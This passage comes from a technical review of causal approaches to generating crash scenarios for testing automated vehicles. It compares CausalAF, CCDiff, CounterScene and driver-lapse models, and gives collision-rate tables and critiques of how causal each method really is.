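The proof treats a scene's probability as a product with one factor for each object. It assumes that each factor is largest when the network's input is exactly the object's true causes, and that it shrinks as the input differs more from them. Multiplying the factors then gives the result, so the proof adds little to its assumptions.

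The theorem is doubtful for unnecessary arrows. An unnecessary arrow only gives the network one more object as input, and a flexible network can learn to ignore it. The best collision rate the network could reach would therefore be at least as high as without the arrow. Unnecessary arrows may well slow training, but the theorem is about the result at convergence.

### Collision rates against other generators

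Ding and colleagues tested CausalAF in a two-dimensional simulator on three scenes based on the American and European classifications of pre-crash scenarios. The first was the pedestrian scene. In the second, at an intersection, another vehicle runs a red light and hits the ego vehicle from the side. In the third, on a highway, the ego vehicle changes lanes to pass a parked car that hides an oncoming vehicle. The ego vehicle follows a rule to brake for whatever its radar detects, so it crashes only if the radar is blocked and it has too little distance to stop. They chose this rule to exclude unrealistic crashes.

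The closest competitor was Learning to Collide, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. It also uses structure, a Bayesian network that describes how the objects relate.

| Scene | Learning to Collide | CausalAF |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.63 ± 0.28 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 0.69 ± 0.41 | 0.83 ± 0.13 |
| Highway | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.91 ± 0.06 |

CausalAF had the highest collision rate in every scene, but only the intersection result is clearly separate from its competitor's. In the other two, the ranges overlap, and for the pedestrian crossing, Learning to Collide's range extends well above CausalAF's mean. CausalAF was much more consistent, which matters to a developer who can't keep repeating training until a run succeeds.

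CausalAF also beat three methods that don't use an expert graph, and versions of itself without the masks. One of the three methods, STRIVE, learns what normal driving looks like from recorded traffic before it searches for crashes, but the collision rate used to compare the methods doesn't measure how closely a scenario resembles normal driving.

### Training driving policies on the generated scenes

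Ding and colleagues then trained driving policies with four reinforcement learning algorithms, running each algorithm once on ordinary scenes with randomly chosen settings and once on CausalAF's scenes. They tested every policy on scenes from four sources, including Multi-modal Generation, another of the team's earlier methods. The table gives the range of collision rates across the four algorithms and three types of scene.

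| Source of the test scenes | Trained on ordinary scenes | Trained on CausalAF scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 2–12% | 0–3% |
| Learning to Collide | 44–79% | 1–4% |
| Multi-modal Generation | 48–87% | 1–6% |
| CausalAF | 80–98% | 7–16% |

The policies trained on CausalAF's scenes also did much better on scenes from the other two generators, so they had learned more than how to avoid collisions in CausalAF's own scenes. But the team did not train any policies on the other generators' scenes, and training on any sufficiently dangerous scenes might have worked just as well. The team also reported only collision rates, so a policy that crawled past every parked car would do well even if it were too slow for passengers to want to use.

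The main limitation, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, is that they assume the human-supplied graph is always correct, which may not hold in complicated scenes. Even the pedestrian graph is questionable, because it has no arrow from the parked vehicle to the pedestrian. A van that hides the pedestrian from the driver also hides the car from the pedestrian, who might otherwise have waited. The team suggests discovering graphs automatically from data as a possible remedy, but this would give up part of the appeal of having people supply the structure.

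### Expert models of what makes traffic critical

Human causal knowledge can also help testers decide what a scenario should contain. Koopmann and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, study "criticality", roughly the combined risk to everyone in a traffic situation. Their method, which doesn't generate scenes, estimates how much a factor such as heavy rain, low friction or a blocked view contributes to criticality, and which precautions would reduce the effect.

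The first step is to check that the factor is associated with danger. Neurohr (2021) searched GIDAS, a German database of investigated accidents, and found that a blocked view was associated with 2,701 of 12,394 urban accidents involving a car, or about 22%. This justifies investigating blocked views, but it does not show how many of those accidents would have happened without one.

Experts then draw a graph that leads from the factor to a measure of criticality, such as how hard the car has to brake. They also define a context, for example a junction with no other relevant vehicles, because a graph for every situation would be unmanageable. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out a direct influence, whereas drawing an arrow only allows for one.

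The graph determines which variables the team has to record in order to separate cause from coincidence. If $X$ is the factor, $Y$ the measure of criticality and $Z$ a sufficient set of other variables, then

$$P(Y\mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y\mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

This calculation gave the correct braking rate in the earlier example of pedestrians stepping out, where $Z$ was whether the driver had already decided to yield.

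Koopmann and colleagues' main example is low friction between tyres and road. Their graph has about 40 variables, from the dew point to the condition of the road surface. Using software that analyses such graphs, they found that nine measurements, including tyre pressure, speed and planned steering, would be enough to isolate the effect of friction. All nine can come from the vehicle's own systems, satellite positioning or an inspection of the tyres. This result depends on the graph being right, and in 2022 the team had not yet estimated the effect from data.

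They also constructed an example of how a wrong graph can go unnoticed. An expert's model gave heavy rain different causes from those in the true model, but predicted exactly the same amount of it. A check that compared only how often it rained therefore showed no difference between the two models. A measure of how strongly each variable influenced the others showed a small difference.

In *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, Neurohr (2023) estimated the probabilities in an experts' graph of this kind from 900 simulation runs, each with a sampled combination of speeds, positions, parked cars and weather. The scene was a junction in the CARLA simulator, where a cyclist ignores the ego vehicle's right of way and up to seven parked cars may block the view. The ego vehicle relied on a front camera.

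A view blocked by parked cars increased the braking the ego vehicle needed by 2.01 metres per second squared (82%), from about 2.5 to about 4.5. Poor light added 0.85 compared with good light. Heavy rain had almost no effect (−0.03) because CARLA did not simulate its consequences. Neurohr concluded that the driving system failed in the simulation and that the simulation was inadequate for rain.

The rain result shows both the use and the weakness of expert graphs. The experts expected rain to matter, so they recognised the zero effect as a fault in the simulator instead of concluding that rain is harmless. The figure for parked cars may also be wrong for real roads, because it comes from CARLA's camera images and one simple driving program, and nobody has compared it with real junctions.

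Koopmann and colleagues propose a more general check for simulators. A graph often has several sufficient sets of variables $Z$, and all of them should give the same causal effect. If two of these sets give different effects when calculated from simulated data, the simulator probably does not follow the graph.

Koopmann and colleagues' friction graph contains only one moving vehicle, a serious restriction for pre-crash scenarios. When two drivers react to each other, the causal arrows form a loop, which the method does not allow. The researchers suggest modelling how the variables develop over time, so that one driver's action now affects the other's a moment later, but leave this to future work. A peer-reviewed version, *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Putze and colleagues, 2025), keeps friction as its main example and measures the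 effect by the Brake-Threat-Number, which compares the braking a car needs with the braking available to it.

### Written causes and drivers' gaze in crash videos

Causal-VidSyn uses human knowledge in a looser form than a graph. In *Causal-Entity Reflected Egocentric Traffic Accident Video Synthesis*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a video diffusion model written explanations of crashes and recordings of where people looked. The model generates short clips from the view of a car's front camera. A user might supply a clip of a pedestrian accident and change "pedestrian" to "motorbike" in the description. The model should then replace the pedestrian with a motorbike and leave the street unchanged. Li and colleagues found that existing models often failed to produce the new road user or left out the collision.

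The written explanations come from MM-AU, a collection of 11,727 accident videos with a description of each accident's cause and advice on how to prevent it. For the gaze data, ten licensed drivers watched 9,727 of these videos while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, producing 1.54 million frames. The team grouped similar accidents so that viewers would get better at spotting the danger. The data therefore show where people look when they expect a crash, which is presumably not where a driver who fails to notice a cyclist is looking.

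Training has three stages of 10,000 steps each. The first is ordinary diffusion training on crash videos and their descriptions. In the second, the model also trains on the reversed videos, paired with the advice on prevention, since a crash in reverse looks like a danger receding. A penalty pushes the model's outputs for the two directions apart, so that it focuses on what changes between them. Li and colleagues describe the reversed video as a counterfactual intervention, but it does not meet the definition used here because it does not show what would happen if the driver braked earlier.

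The third stage links parts of the image to the cause of the crash. The model divides each frame into patches and, with help from the gaze data, selects the quarter that seem most relevant. It then picks the cause of the accident from five written options. The selected patches should indicate the correct option, while the remaining patches should favour none of the five. To discourage the model from relying on scenery, the team also replaces some of the background with noise and penalises the model if its answers change. They remove all of these extra parts after training, so a user needs to supply only text, or text and a video.

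Li and colleagues tested video editing on 3,000 clips. They measured "causal sensitivity" with the CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches a text. Causal-VidSyn scored 28.7, compared with 26.9 for Abductive-OAVD, the model it builds on. With Causal-VidSyn, the new road user appeared in the area where people had looked in the original video 55.4% of the time, compared with 49.4% for Abductive-OAVD. The two models scored almost the same on a standard measure of video quality.

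Part of the advantage may come from longer training, because Causal-VidSyn received 30,000 steps and the competing models that the team fine-tuned received 10,000. The team also removed components one by one and found that the reversed videos produced nearly all of the gain in CLIP score. The score was 26.9 without them, 28.6 with them and 28.7 for the complete model. The gaze data produced most of the improvement in where the road user appeared, raising that score from 50.4% to 55.4%. This improvement does come from human knowledge, although a test based on gaze favours a model trained on gaze.

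Neither measure shows that the crash happens for the stated reason. A clear picture of a car hitting a cyclist would get a high CLIP score whether or not the driver's failure to notice the cyclist caused the collision. Li and colleagues observe that some competing models got unreasonably high scores by drawing very large objects.

In a more practical test, reported in the paper's *Supplementary Material*, the team used the generated videos to train a system that anticipates accidents. Compared with training on real accident videos, average precision rose from 0.701 to 0.758, but the area under the curve, another measure of accuracy, fell from 0.774 to 0.689. The generator also failed in very bright or dark scenes, with large vehicles close to the camera, and with unusual events such as a cyclist riding on a motorway. The last failure counts against the view that descriptions can make up for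 scarce data, because the text named the cause correctly and the model still could not produce the scene.

Each clip consists of 16 frames and can't change once the model has generated it. It can help train or test the software that recognises danger, but the cyclist in the video can't respond if the ego vehicle brakes.

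## Second view: infer who affects whom in each scene and change one road user

CausalAF's pedestrian graph covers four objects in one kind of crash, but real traffic is far more crowded. According to *CaFe*, a scene in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains 68 road users on average, and about 19 of them do something other than stay parked or hold their speed. A graph of 68 road users has 4,556 possible arrows, and the correct ones change as the scene unfolds. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning for driving models, gives the example of a vehicle to the left of the ego vehicle, which has no influence while the ego vehicle drives straight but matters once the ego vehicle plans to change lanes. Nobody can draw such graphs by hand for thousands of scenes, so researchers who hold the second view have a model infer them.

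The inferred graph can be sparse, because each driver responds to only a few others. In the labels that Roelofs and colleagues collected, only 13% of road users influenced the car that recorded the scene. A sparse graph also helps a tester choose whom to change. Many scenes stay safe because a car waits at a junction, a driver leaves a gap, or a pedestrian holds back at the kerb. If a generator changes that one behaviour and lets everyone else respond as usual, it can produce a crash while distorting the recorded traffic much less than a generator that pushes every vehicle towards a collision.

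### How CCDiff chooses whom to steer

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation*, developed CCDiff to deal with a conflict between control and realism. A guided diffusion model usually adds the two goals together. At each denoising step, one term moves the paths towards a collision and another moves them back towards normal driving. For some vehicles the terms pull in opposite directions, and the sum serves neither goal well. Lin and colleagues therefore state the task as a constrained problem:

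$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$$

$\pi$ is the policy that drives the simulated road users, and $\tau$ is the resulting scene. $R$ rewards collisions, or whatever else the tester wants, $C$ measures how far the driving departs from the logs, and $\kappa$ is the largest departure allowed. CCDiff limits the number of vehicles it steers and the number of arrows in the graph instead of enforcing $\kappa$ directly. This reduced the conflict between the goals, whose terms opposed each other for 4.8% of vehicles, compared with 9.1% in CTG, the older diffusion model. But limiting the number of steered vehicles doesn't limit how strangely each one drives.

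The arrows belong to what Lin and colleagues call a decision causal graph, which they define by conditional independence. There is no arrow from road user $i$ to road user $j$ if

$$a_t^{(j)} \perp s_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(-i)}$$

where $a_t^{(j)}$ is $j$'s next action, $s_t^{(i)}$ is $i$'s movement so far and $s_t^{(-i)}$ is everyone else's. In words, once you know how everyone else has moved, knowing how $i$ has moved doesn't help you predict what $j$ will do.

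CCDiff builds its graph from attention weights instead of testing for this independence. Attention weights set how much each part of the input contributes to a transformer's output. CCDiff keeps the weight for each pair of road users if their time-to-collision is at most 3 seconds and sets it to 0 otherwise.

CCDiff then ranks the road users by how heavily they interact. For each one, it starts a group and goes through the others in order, adding anyone who is linked to every existing member. The road user's score is the sum of the link weights within its group. Suppose cars A, B and C are all linked to each other with weight 0.3, and car D is linked only to A, with weight 0.5. If CCDiff goes through the cars in alphabetical order, A, B and C each score 0.9 and D scores 0.5, so D ranks last even though its link to A is the strongest. The ranking favours vehicles that all conflict with one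 another, whether or not the ego vehicle is among them.

Only the top-ranked vehicles receive the term that moves paths towards a collision. CCDiff also adjusts how strongly these vehicles respond to others. It computes one prediction from a driver's own movement alone and another that includes the road users with arrows to that driver, and combines them:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi(a\mid \text{own})^{1-w}\;\pi(a\mid \text{own and linked})^{w}$$

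The weight $w$ lies between 1 and 2. If the probability that a driver brakes is 0.2 in the first prediction and 0.6 in the second, $w = 1.5$ raises it to about 0.79. Lin and colleagues interpret this step as a do-intervention because it specifies which road users are a driver's causal parents.

One of the paper's scenes has three cars in a row. CTG makes the rear car accelerate into the middle one, which has not braked. CCDiff produces a crash with a cause that a driver would recognise. It makes the middle car brake to keep its distance from the car in front, and the rear car, travelling at normal speed, runs into it.

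### CCDiff against other generators on nuScenes

Lin and colleagues compared CCDiff with five other generators on 100 nuScenes scenes. Each method received 3 seconds of recorded traffic and generated the next 10 seconds in closed loop. The table gives the raw results when each method could control five road users and updated the scene every half second. BITS, SimNet and TrafficSim are earlier learned simulators. The comfort distance measures how much the smoothness of the generated driving differs from that of the recorded driving.

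| Method | Scenes with a collision | Off-road rate | FDE (metres) | Comfort distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNet | 36% | 2.67% | 5.26 | 3.16 |
| BITS | 39% | 0.63% | 4.67 | 9.42 |
| TrafficSim | 41% | 2.48% | 6.23 | 10.99 |
| CTG | 42% | 1.09% | 7.40 | 2.59 |
| CCDiff | 46% | 1.02% | 6.59 | 2.25 |
| STRIVE | 53% | 7.50% | 13.00 | 10.67 |

STRIVE produced more collisions than CCDiff here and in every other test that varied the number of controlled road users, but its paths ended about twice as far from the recorded ones as CCDiff's did. CTG's results were closer to CCDiff's. It produced slightly more collisions with two controlled road users (43% against 40%) and with four (46% against 43%). With ten or more, CCDiff produced more collisions, while CTG had a slightly better combined realism score (0.82 against 0.80 with ten). The differences in collision rate between CTG and CCDiff amount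 to a few scenes in a hundred, and the *CCDiff* supplement, which gives the raw figures, reports no margins of error.

CCDiff's advantage shrank when the scene was updated less often. TrafficSim produced at least as many collisions as CCDiff at every update interval from one to five seconds, though its realism was poor. At five seconds, CTG again had a better realism score than CCDiff, 0.53 against 0.49.

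The combined score sets the best method in the comparison to 1 and the worst to 0 on each measure, then averages across the measures, so a method's score depends on which other methods are included. The collision rate covers crashes between any two road users, so a scene can count as a success even if the ego vehicle isn't in the crash. Such a scene would be of limited use for testing the ego vehicle.

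### CounterScene and the driver who gives way

Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start from a recorded scene in which nothing went wrong and ask which road user's behaviour kept it safe. In one scene, a car on a side road waits for the ego vehicle to pass before joining the main road, and CounterScene generates a version in which the car does not wait.

To choose the road user, a program compares the ego vehicle's recorded path with everyone else's. For each pair it finds the two points that lie closest together, even if the vehicles reached them at different times. The midpoint is the conflict point, and the difference between the times is the arrival gap $\Delta t$. If the paths cross, the danger score is

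$$s = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{\Delta t + 0.5}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed at the conflict point in metres per second. The 0.5 keeps the score finite when both vehicles arrive together.

In an invented example, the ego vehicle drives through a junction at 8 metres per second and two cars cross its path at right angles. Car A crosses at 6 metres per second, 1.5 seconds after the ego vehicle. Its speed relative to the ego vehicle is 10 metres per second, so it scores 10 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 5. Car B crosses at 15 metres per second, 4.5 seconds after the ego vehicle. Its relative speed is 17 metres per second, so it scores 17 / (4.5 + 0.5) = 3.4. CounterScene would choose car A, because a smaller change in timing would bring it into the ego vehicle's path.

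For vehicles travelling in roughly the same direction, the score is the relative speed divided by the sum of the smallest distance between the paths and one metre. These vehicles rank below crossing ones whatever their scores. If car C came up behind the ego vehicle 7 metres per second faster and their paths touched, it would score 7, but CounterScene would still choose car A. The order of priority is a human judgement about which conflicts matter, so the method still relies partly on expert knowledge.

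CounterScene makes this choice once, before the simulation starts. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that the most relevant vehicle can change as traffic moves. Their system, CARS, rescores the surrounding vehicles at every step and switches targets if another vehicle scores higher for several steps in a row. It switched in 12–16% of runs, so by the system's own scores, a fixed choice would have been adequate most of the time.

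CounterScene's generator is a diffusion model with a "causal interaction graph". For each pair of road users, a small neural network takes in their relative position and speed, their time-to-collision, and their distance and speed near the point where their paths may cross. Its output adjusts the attention between them. This is meant to let a change in one vehicle's behaviour affect the vehicles in conflict with it while leaving the rest of the scene alone. The network learns these adjustments as the diffusion model learns to remove noise from recorded scenes, and the training includes no examples of what happens when someone changes a driver's behaviour.

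### Removing the distance and then the time between two vehicles

Two vehicles whose paths cross avoid a collision either because one of them stays away from the conflict point or because they reach it at different times. CounterScene's guidance removes both margins. Leaving out a term that keeps the motion smooth, the quantity it minimises is

$$m(p)\,\big[\lambda_s\big(\lVert x_e - c\rVert + \lVert x_a - c\rVert\big) + \lambda_t \lVert x_e - x_a\rVert\big]$$

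where $c$ is the conflict point, and $x_e$ and $x_a$ are the positions of the ego vehicle and the chosen vehicle at their target arrival times. The first part draws the chosen vehicle to the conflict point. The second brings the two vehicles together there. The weights $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_t$ depend on the type of conflict and the danger score.

Progress $p$ runs from 0 to 1. The multiplier $m(p)$ starts at 0.2, so the guidance is weak while the scene takes shape, and rises to 3.0. From $p = 0.5$ onwards, the program also multiplies the arrival gap by $1-p$. For car A, the target gap would fall from 1.5 seconds to 0.75 seconds at the halfway point, to 0.3 seconds at $p = 0.8$ and to zero at the end. The diffusion model must generate a plausible path that meets this timing. The program leaves the other vehicles unguided, so they can respond in closed loop.

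The paper defines $p$ inconsistently, which affects how to interpret the result. The main text describes $p$ as progress through denoising, but the appendix defines it as progress through the simulated scene. Under the second definition, the guidance towards a crash is up to 15 times stronger at the end of a run than at the beginning. Jing and colleagues attribute the growing number of collisions in longer scenes to interactions that develop naturally, but that explanation would be harder to defend if the guidance also grew stronger as the scene went on.

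Second, the guidance includes the term $\lVert x_e - c\rVert$, the ego vehicle's own distance from the conflict point. Jing and colleagues write that the guidance changes only the chosen vehicle's path, in which case this term has no effect. If the program does apply the term, the guidance also steers the ego vehicle into the crash, and the scene no longer has a single cause.

### CounterScene's collision rates and where they tie

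Jing and colleagues also tested on 100 nuScenes scenes, with up to 10 seconds of generated traffic. The table averages the results for scenes of 8, 9 and 10 seconds. CTG++ is a version of CTG that takes instructions in ordinary language, and VAE is a plain variational autoencoder.

| Method | Collision rate | ADE (metres) | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 2.0% | 2.48 | 0.2% |
| CTG++ | 3.7% | 2.96 | 0.2% |
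| VAE | 13.3% | 3.09 | 1.0% |
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 | 0.8% |
| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 | 2.3% |
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 | 1.9% |

CounterScene produced the most collisions and stayed closest to the recorded paths, but its vehicles left the road about nine times as often as CTG's and more than twice as often as STRIVE's. Its collision rate was about 7 percentage points higher than that of STRIVE, which had the next most collisions, and about 10 points higher than that of CCDiff, which Jing and colleagues call the strongest competitor.

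CCDiff's collision rates are much lower here than in its own paper because Jing and colleagues count only crashes that involve the ego vehicle. In the main text, they count a crash only if the other vehicle is the one CounterScene selected. In the appendix, they count the ego vehicle's crashes with any vehicle, so some of the collisions may be unrelated to the selected vehicle.

Each method generated 16 versions of every scene, and the team kept the most dangerous one. A collision rate of 22.7% therefore means that the most dangerous version ended in a collision in fewer than a quarter of the scenes. The rates also vary considerably with scene length. CCDiff's rate was 5% in 6-second scenes, 18% in 7-second scenes, where it tied with CounterScene, and 9% in 8-second scenes. CounterScene's rate at 10 seconds was 26% in one table and 32% in another.

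CounterScene also selected its target and conflict point using the recorded future, which a generator normally lacks. A conflict point between two recorded paths may help keep the generated paths near the recording, which would lower the displacement error.

The team then tested the models, without further training, on 100 nuPlan scenes from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The team had removed uneventful scenes such as queues.

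| Length of scene | CCDiff collisions | CounterScene collisions | CCDiff ADE | CounterScene ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 14.1% | 5.4% | 0.69 m | 0.54 m |
| 5 seconds | 28.3% | 22.8% | 1.56 m | 1.11 m |
| 7 seconds | 40.2% | 40.2% | 2.53 m | 2.02 m |

CounterScene's paths were again closer to the recording, but it produced fewer collisions than CCDiff in the shorter scenes and the same share in the longest. Jing and colleagues see this as a strength, arguing that CounterScene first creates near misses that force the ego vehicle to brake hard, and that these develop into collisions if the scene continues.

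Their hard-braking figures offer little support for this. CounterScene scored 17.6% at 3 seconds and CCDiff 17.2%. The measure also covers every vehicle's braking, not just the ego vehicle's, and its formula multiplies the size of a vehicle's acceleration by the cosine of its heading. A vehicle facing the negative direction of the coordinate system therefore counts as braking hard when it speeds up hard.

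### How causal the graphs and scores are

A researcher using a structural causal model would estimate one driver's effect on a scene by overriding that driver's action, letting everyone else respond according to their own rules, and comparing the outcomes. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining how groups of software agents behave, does this by replacing one agent's actions, using a learned causal model to work out how the others adapt, and averaging over several replacements. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) measures a road user's effect more simply, as the average distance by which the ego vehicle's path changes when that road user is removed. Neither CCDiff's weights nor CounterScene's score estimates such an effect.

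CCDiff's definition is reasonable if the data contain every confounder. If two drivers slow down because they both hear a siren that the log doesn't record, the definition puts an arrow between them even though neither affects the other. *CausalDriveBench* has a separate type of link for pairs of road users who may share an unrecorded cause. The graphs in CCDiff and CounterScene have no such link.

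The computation departs further from the definition. Attention weights measure how much a model uses an input, and a model can use an input that has no causal influence. The weights are also never exactly zero, so the 3-second rule alone determines which arrows disappear. That rule can remove the most important arrows. A driver who has stopped to let the ego vehicle pass is no longer on course to hit it, so their time-to-collision is infinite and the arrow disappears because the driver reacted. CCDiff would also leave the parked van that hides a pedestrian out of the graph, because the approaching car will pass beside the van without touching it.

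To support their choice of time-to-collision, Lin and colleagues report that collisions in the generated scenes correlated with the number of tightly linked groups in the time-to-collision graph (0.49), but hardly at all with the number in a graph based on distance (0.01). The first correlation should be expected, because time-to-collision measures how soon vehicles will touch, and it doesn't show who was influencing whom. The team acknowledges that its causal reasoning step depends on tuning and is hard to evaluate directly.

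CounterScene starts from a better question, which is whose behaviour keeps the scene safe, but its danger score doesn't measure this. Car A scores 5 whether its driver braked to let the ego vehicle through or happened to arrive 1.5 seconds later. The driver's behaviour kept the scene safe only in the first case. The score also leaves out how the ego vehicle could respond. If car A approaches across an open field and car B emerges from behind a van, the ego vehicle may have time to brake for A but not for B. Changing car B would then cause more crashes, even though B has the lower score.

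The "ghost test" in *CaFe* comes closer to Jing and colleagues' question. When a recorded vehicle slows down, stops or changes lanes, a program simulates a "ghost" copy that continues along the same path at the vehicle's earlier speed. If the ghost runs into another road user who reached that point first, the test counts the recorded manoeuvre as a reaction to that road user. A ghost of car A would hit the ego vehicle only if car A's braking had prevented a collision. The test found about ten reactions per scene, some in chains, such as a queue behind a car that was yielding to a pedestrian. It still has to assume what the driver would otherwise have done, and everyone else in the scene moves as recorded.

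*ScenarioCharacterization* (2026), a toolkit for analysing driving datasets, has a similar component. It makes one road user at a time continue at constant velocity, as if they had failed to react, and measures how much more dangerous the scene becomes. This estimates only the direct effect of the change, because the other road users don't respond to it.

### Whether the guidance is an intervention

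Lin and colleagues' mixing formula doesn't meet the definition of a do-intervention, though they interpret it as one, because it doesn't set any variable in the scene from outside. It combines two predictions learned from the same logs and exaggerates the difference between them. If a driver would really brake 60% of the time, raising that to 79% makes the simulation less causally valid.

Changing one vehicle's path in closed loop, as CounterScene does, is much closer to an intervention. But the model generates the new path together with everyone else's, so the other drivers may respond to a movement that is only planned. *CaFe* describes a way to check for this. A tester runs a scene with a private instruction to one vehicle, then reruns it with the same random numbers and no instruction, while that vehicle replays its earlier motion. The other drivers see the same thing both times, so any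 difference in their behaviour must come from the instruction.

In free-running scenes, the responding driver changed course before the instructed vehicle did in 2.6% of runs when the model had access to other vehicles' plans, and in none when that access was blocked. The experiments used written instructions and did not include CCDiff or CounterScene. The same check would work for collision guidance. Without it, one can't tell whether the surrounding traffic in CounterScene reacts to what the chosen vehicle does or to what the guidance is about to make it do.

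CounterScene's scenes are not strict counterfactuals either. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a counterfactual keeps everything else about the observed situation the same. Here that would include each driver's reaction time, but CounterScene keeps only the opening seconds and draws new random numbers for the rest, so a driver who was alert in the recording may be slow in the generated scene. The team then selects the most dangerous of 16 such draws.

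### The case for needing only the right target

Jing and colleagues would probably reply that a tester only needs to find a vehicle whose behaviour, if changed, leads to an informative crash. A rough score is good enough if it usually finds one, so the tester doesn't need an effect size. How the program chose the vehicle doesn't matter once a closed-loop simulation has produced the crash. Jing and colleagues report that their selection rule produced more collisions than three alternatives with the same generator.

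This is a good defence of the selection step, because a search method can be useful without being a causal estimate, and testers can discard its failures. The defence does not cover how the other road users respond, which depends on the generator, or whether testers can learn anything about the ego vehicle from the crash. If the chosen vehicle swerves into the ego vehicle from a metre away, for example, testers learn little because no driver could have avoided the collision.

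Xiao and colleagues built CARS around this second problem. For each crash, they calculate whether a "careful and competent" driver, as described in a United Nations regulation, would have avoided it in the ego vehicle's place. This reference driver would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes that CARS generated from nuScenes, about twice the share for the best of the earlier methods they tested, which included STRIVE but not CCDiff or CounterScene. The figure depends on the reference, since two other models of a careful driver gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and 73.8% of the crashes were avoidable under all three. In German roundabouts, the main reference driver would have avoided only 57.5% of the crashes. The test is close to a real counterfactual because it replaces one driver in a given encounter and calculates whether the crash would still occur.

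Other researchers question whether one vehicle is enough. In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) select one vehicle to cause the collision and up to two more to restrict the ego vehicle's escape routes, for instance by blocking the next lane. The supporting vehicles are not allowed to hit anything. When the ego vehicle simply replayed its recorded path, 92.6% of attempts succeeded. Ego vehicles that could react avoided some crashes, and adjusting the scenes after failed attempts raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the driving software. The system uses a knowledge base of crash types to assign the roles, so it combines the second view with the first.

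In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a person still chooses by hand which vehicle will threaten the ego vehicle. A diffusion model drives that vehicle, while the background vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. The rule reduces realism somewhat, but anyone can read it and see what makes a background driver brake.

Even when CounterScene chooses the right vehicle to change, it makes that vehicle behave in a way that few real drivers do. The guidance steers the vehicle towards where the ego vehicle will be and adjusts its timing so that they meet. A real driver who pulls out of a side road into someone's path is usually heading for a gap, and has misjudged it or has not seen the other car. The paths may look alike until the last second or two, but then a driver who notices the danger will brake, while the guided vehicle keeps closing in.

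## Third view: model how human drivers come to crash

Human drivers usually crash because they look away at the wrong moment, follow too closely, brake too gently or fall asleep, unlike a guided vehicle, which aims for a collision. Traffic-safety researchers have studied these lapses for decades by investigating real crashes and putting cameras in volunteers' cars. Supporters of the third view want to use this knowledge to build simulated drivers that crash for the same reasons people do.

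A typical driving log gives a car's position and speed but not where the driver was looking, so distraction is one of the hidden causes that mislead a model trained on logs. A camera pointed at the driver records distraction, and a simulation can then include it as an explicit cause.

A tester can also change one such cause without changing the others. Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, give the example of a collision warning. Outside the laboratory, drivers seldom brake because of the warning itself; it makes them look up, and they brake because of what they see. If the model includes the driver's glances away from the road, the tester can end a glance when the warning sounds and calculate what follows. The tester can't do this with a generator that has learned only trajectories, because it doesn't represent glances.

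Finally, researchers can check the results against reconstructions of real crashes, but such checks are uncommon. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, counts 109 studies on the realism of scenarios and road users, of which 13 deal with the validity of crash scenarios.

### Four ways to hit the car in front

Bärgman works at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and the other members of the team work at Volvo Cars. Their model generates rear-end crashes from four mechanisms:

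- Glances off the road: the driver is looking elsewhere and starts braking late.
- Short headway: the driver is watching but is too close to the car in front.
- Weak braking: the driver brakes less hard than the car and the road allow.
- Sleepiness: the driver doesn't respond at all.

To model when a driver brakes, the team used the growth of the leading car's image in the driver's eye. If $\theta$ is the angle that the car fills and $\dot\theta$ is the rate at which this angle grows, the urgency is

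$$\tau^{-1} = \frac{\dot\theta}{\theta} \approx \frac{\text{closing speed}}{\text{gap}}$$

Urgency here is one divided by the time-to-collision. Markkula and colleagues (2016) found that drivers who looked back at the road after urgency had passed 0.2 per second (a time-to-collision of five seconds) responded in just under half a second on average. For drivers who looked back earlier, urgency and response time were unrelated.

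Bärgman and colleagues turned this into a rule. A driver who is watching the road responds when the urgency reaches 0.2. A driver who is looking away at that moment responds on looking back. In both cases the car starts to slow half a second later. Only the part of a glance that extends past the threshold delays the response.

### A two-second glance, step by step

In this invented example, two cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 33 metres apart. The leading car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops after 3.3 seconds. Just as it starts to brake, the driver behind looks down for two seconds.

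After one second, the leading car has slowed to 14 metres per second and the gap is 30 metres. The closing speed is 6 metres per second, so the urgency is 6 / 30 = 0.2. An attentive driver would respond now and start slowing at 1.5 seconds. The distracted driver looks up at 2 seconds, when the gap is 21 metres, and starts slowing at 2.5 seconds, when it is about 14 metres. The leading car will travel another 2 metres before it stops, which leaves the car behind 16 metres. Stopping from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared takes 25 metres, so the car behind hits the stationary car at 42 km/h.

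The same leading car produces very different outcomes with other drivers behind it. The figures assume that the brakes reach full force at once.

| Driver behind | Braking (m/s²) | Speed difference at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Watching, 33 metres behind | 8 | No crash, 11 metres to spare |
| Watching, 33 metres behind | 5 | 22 km/h |
| Watching, 15 metres behind | 6 | 21 km/h |
| Two-second glance, 33 metres behind | 8 | 42 km/h |
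| Two-second glance, 33 metres behind | 5 | 55 km/h |
| Asleep, 33 metres behind | None | 72 km/h |

The mechanisms also combine. The crash in the third row happens only with both the short gap and the moderate braking, since an attentive driver who braked at 6 metres per second squared from 33 metres back would have stopped in time.

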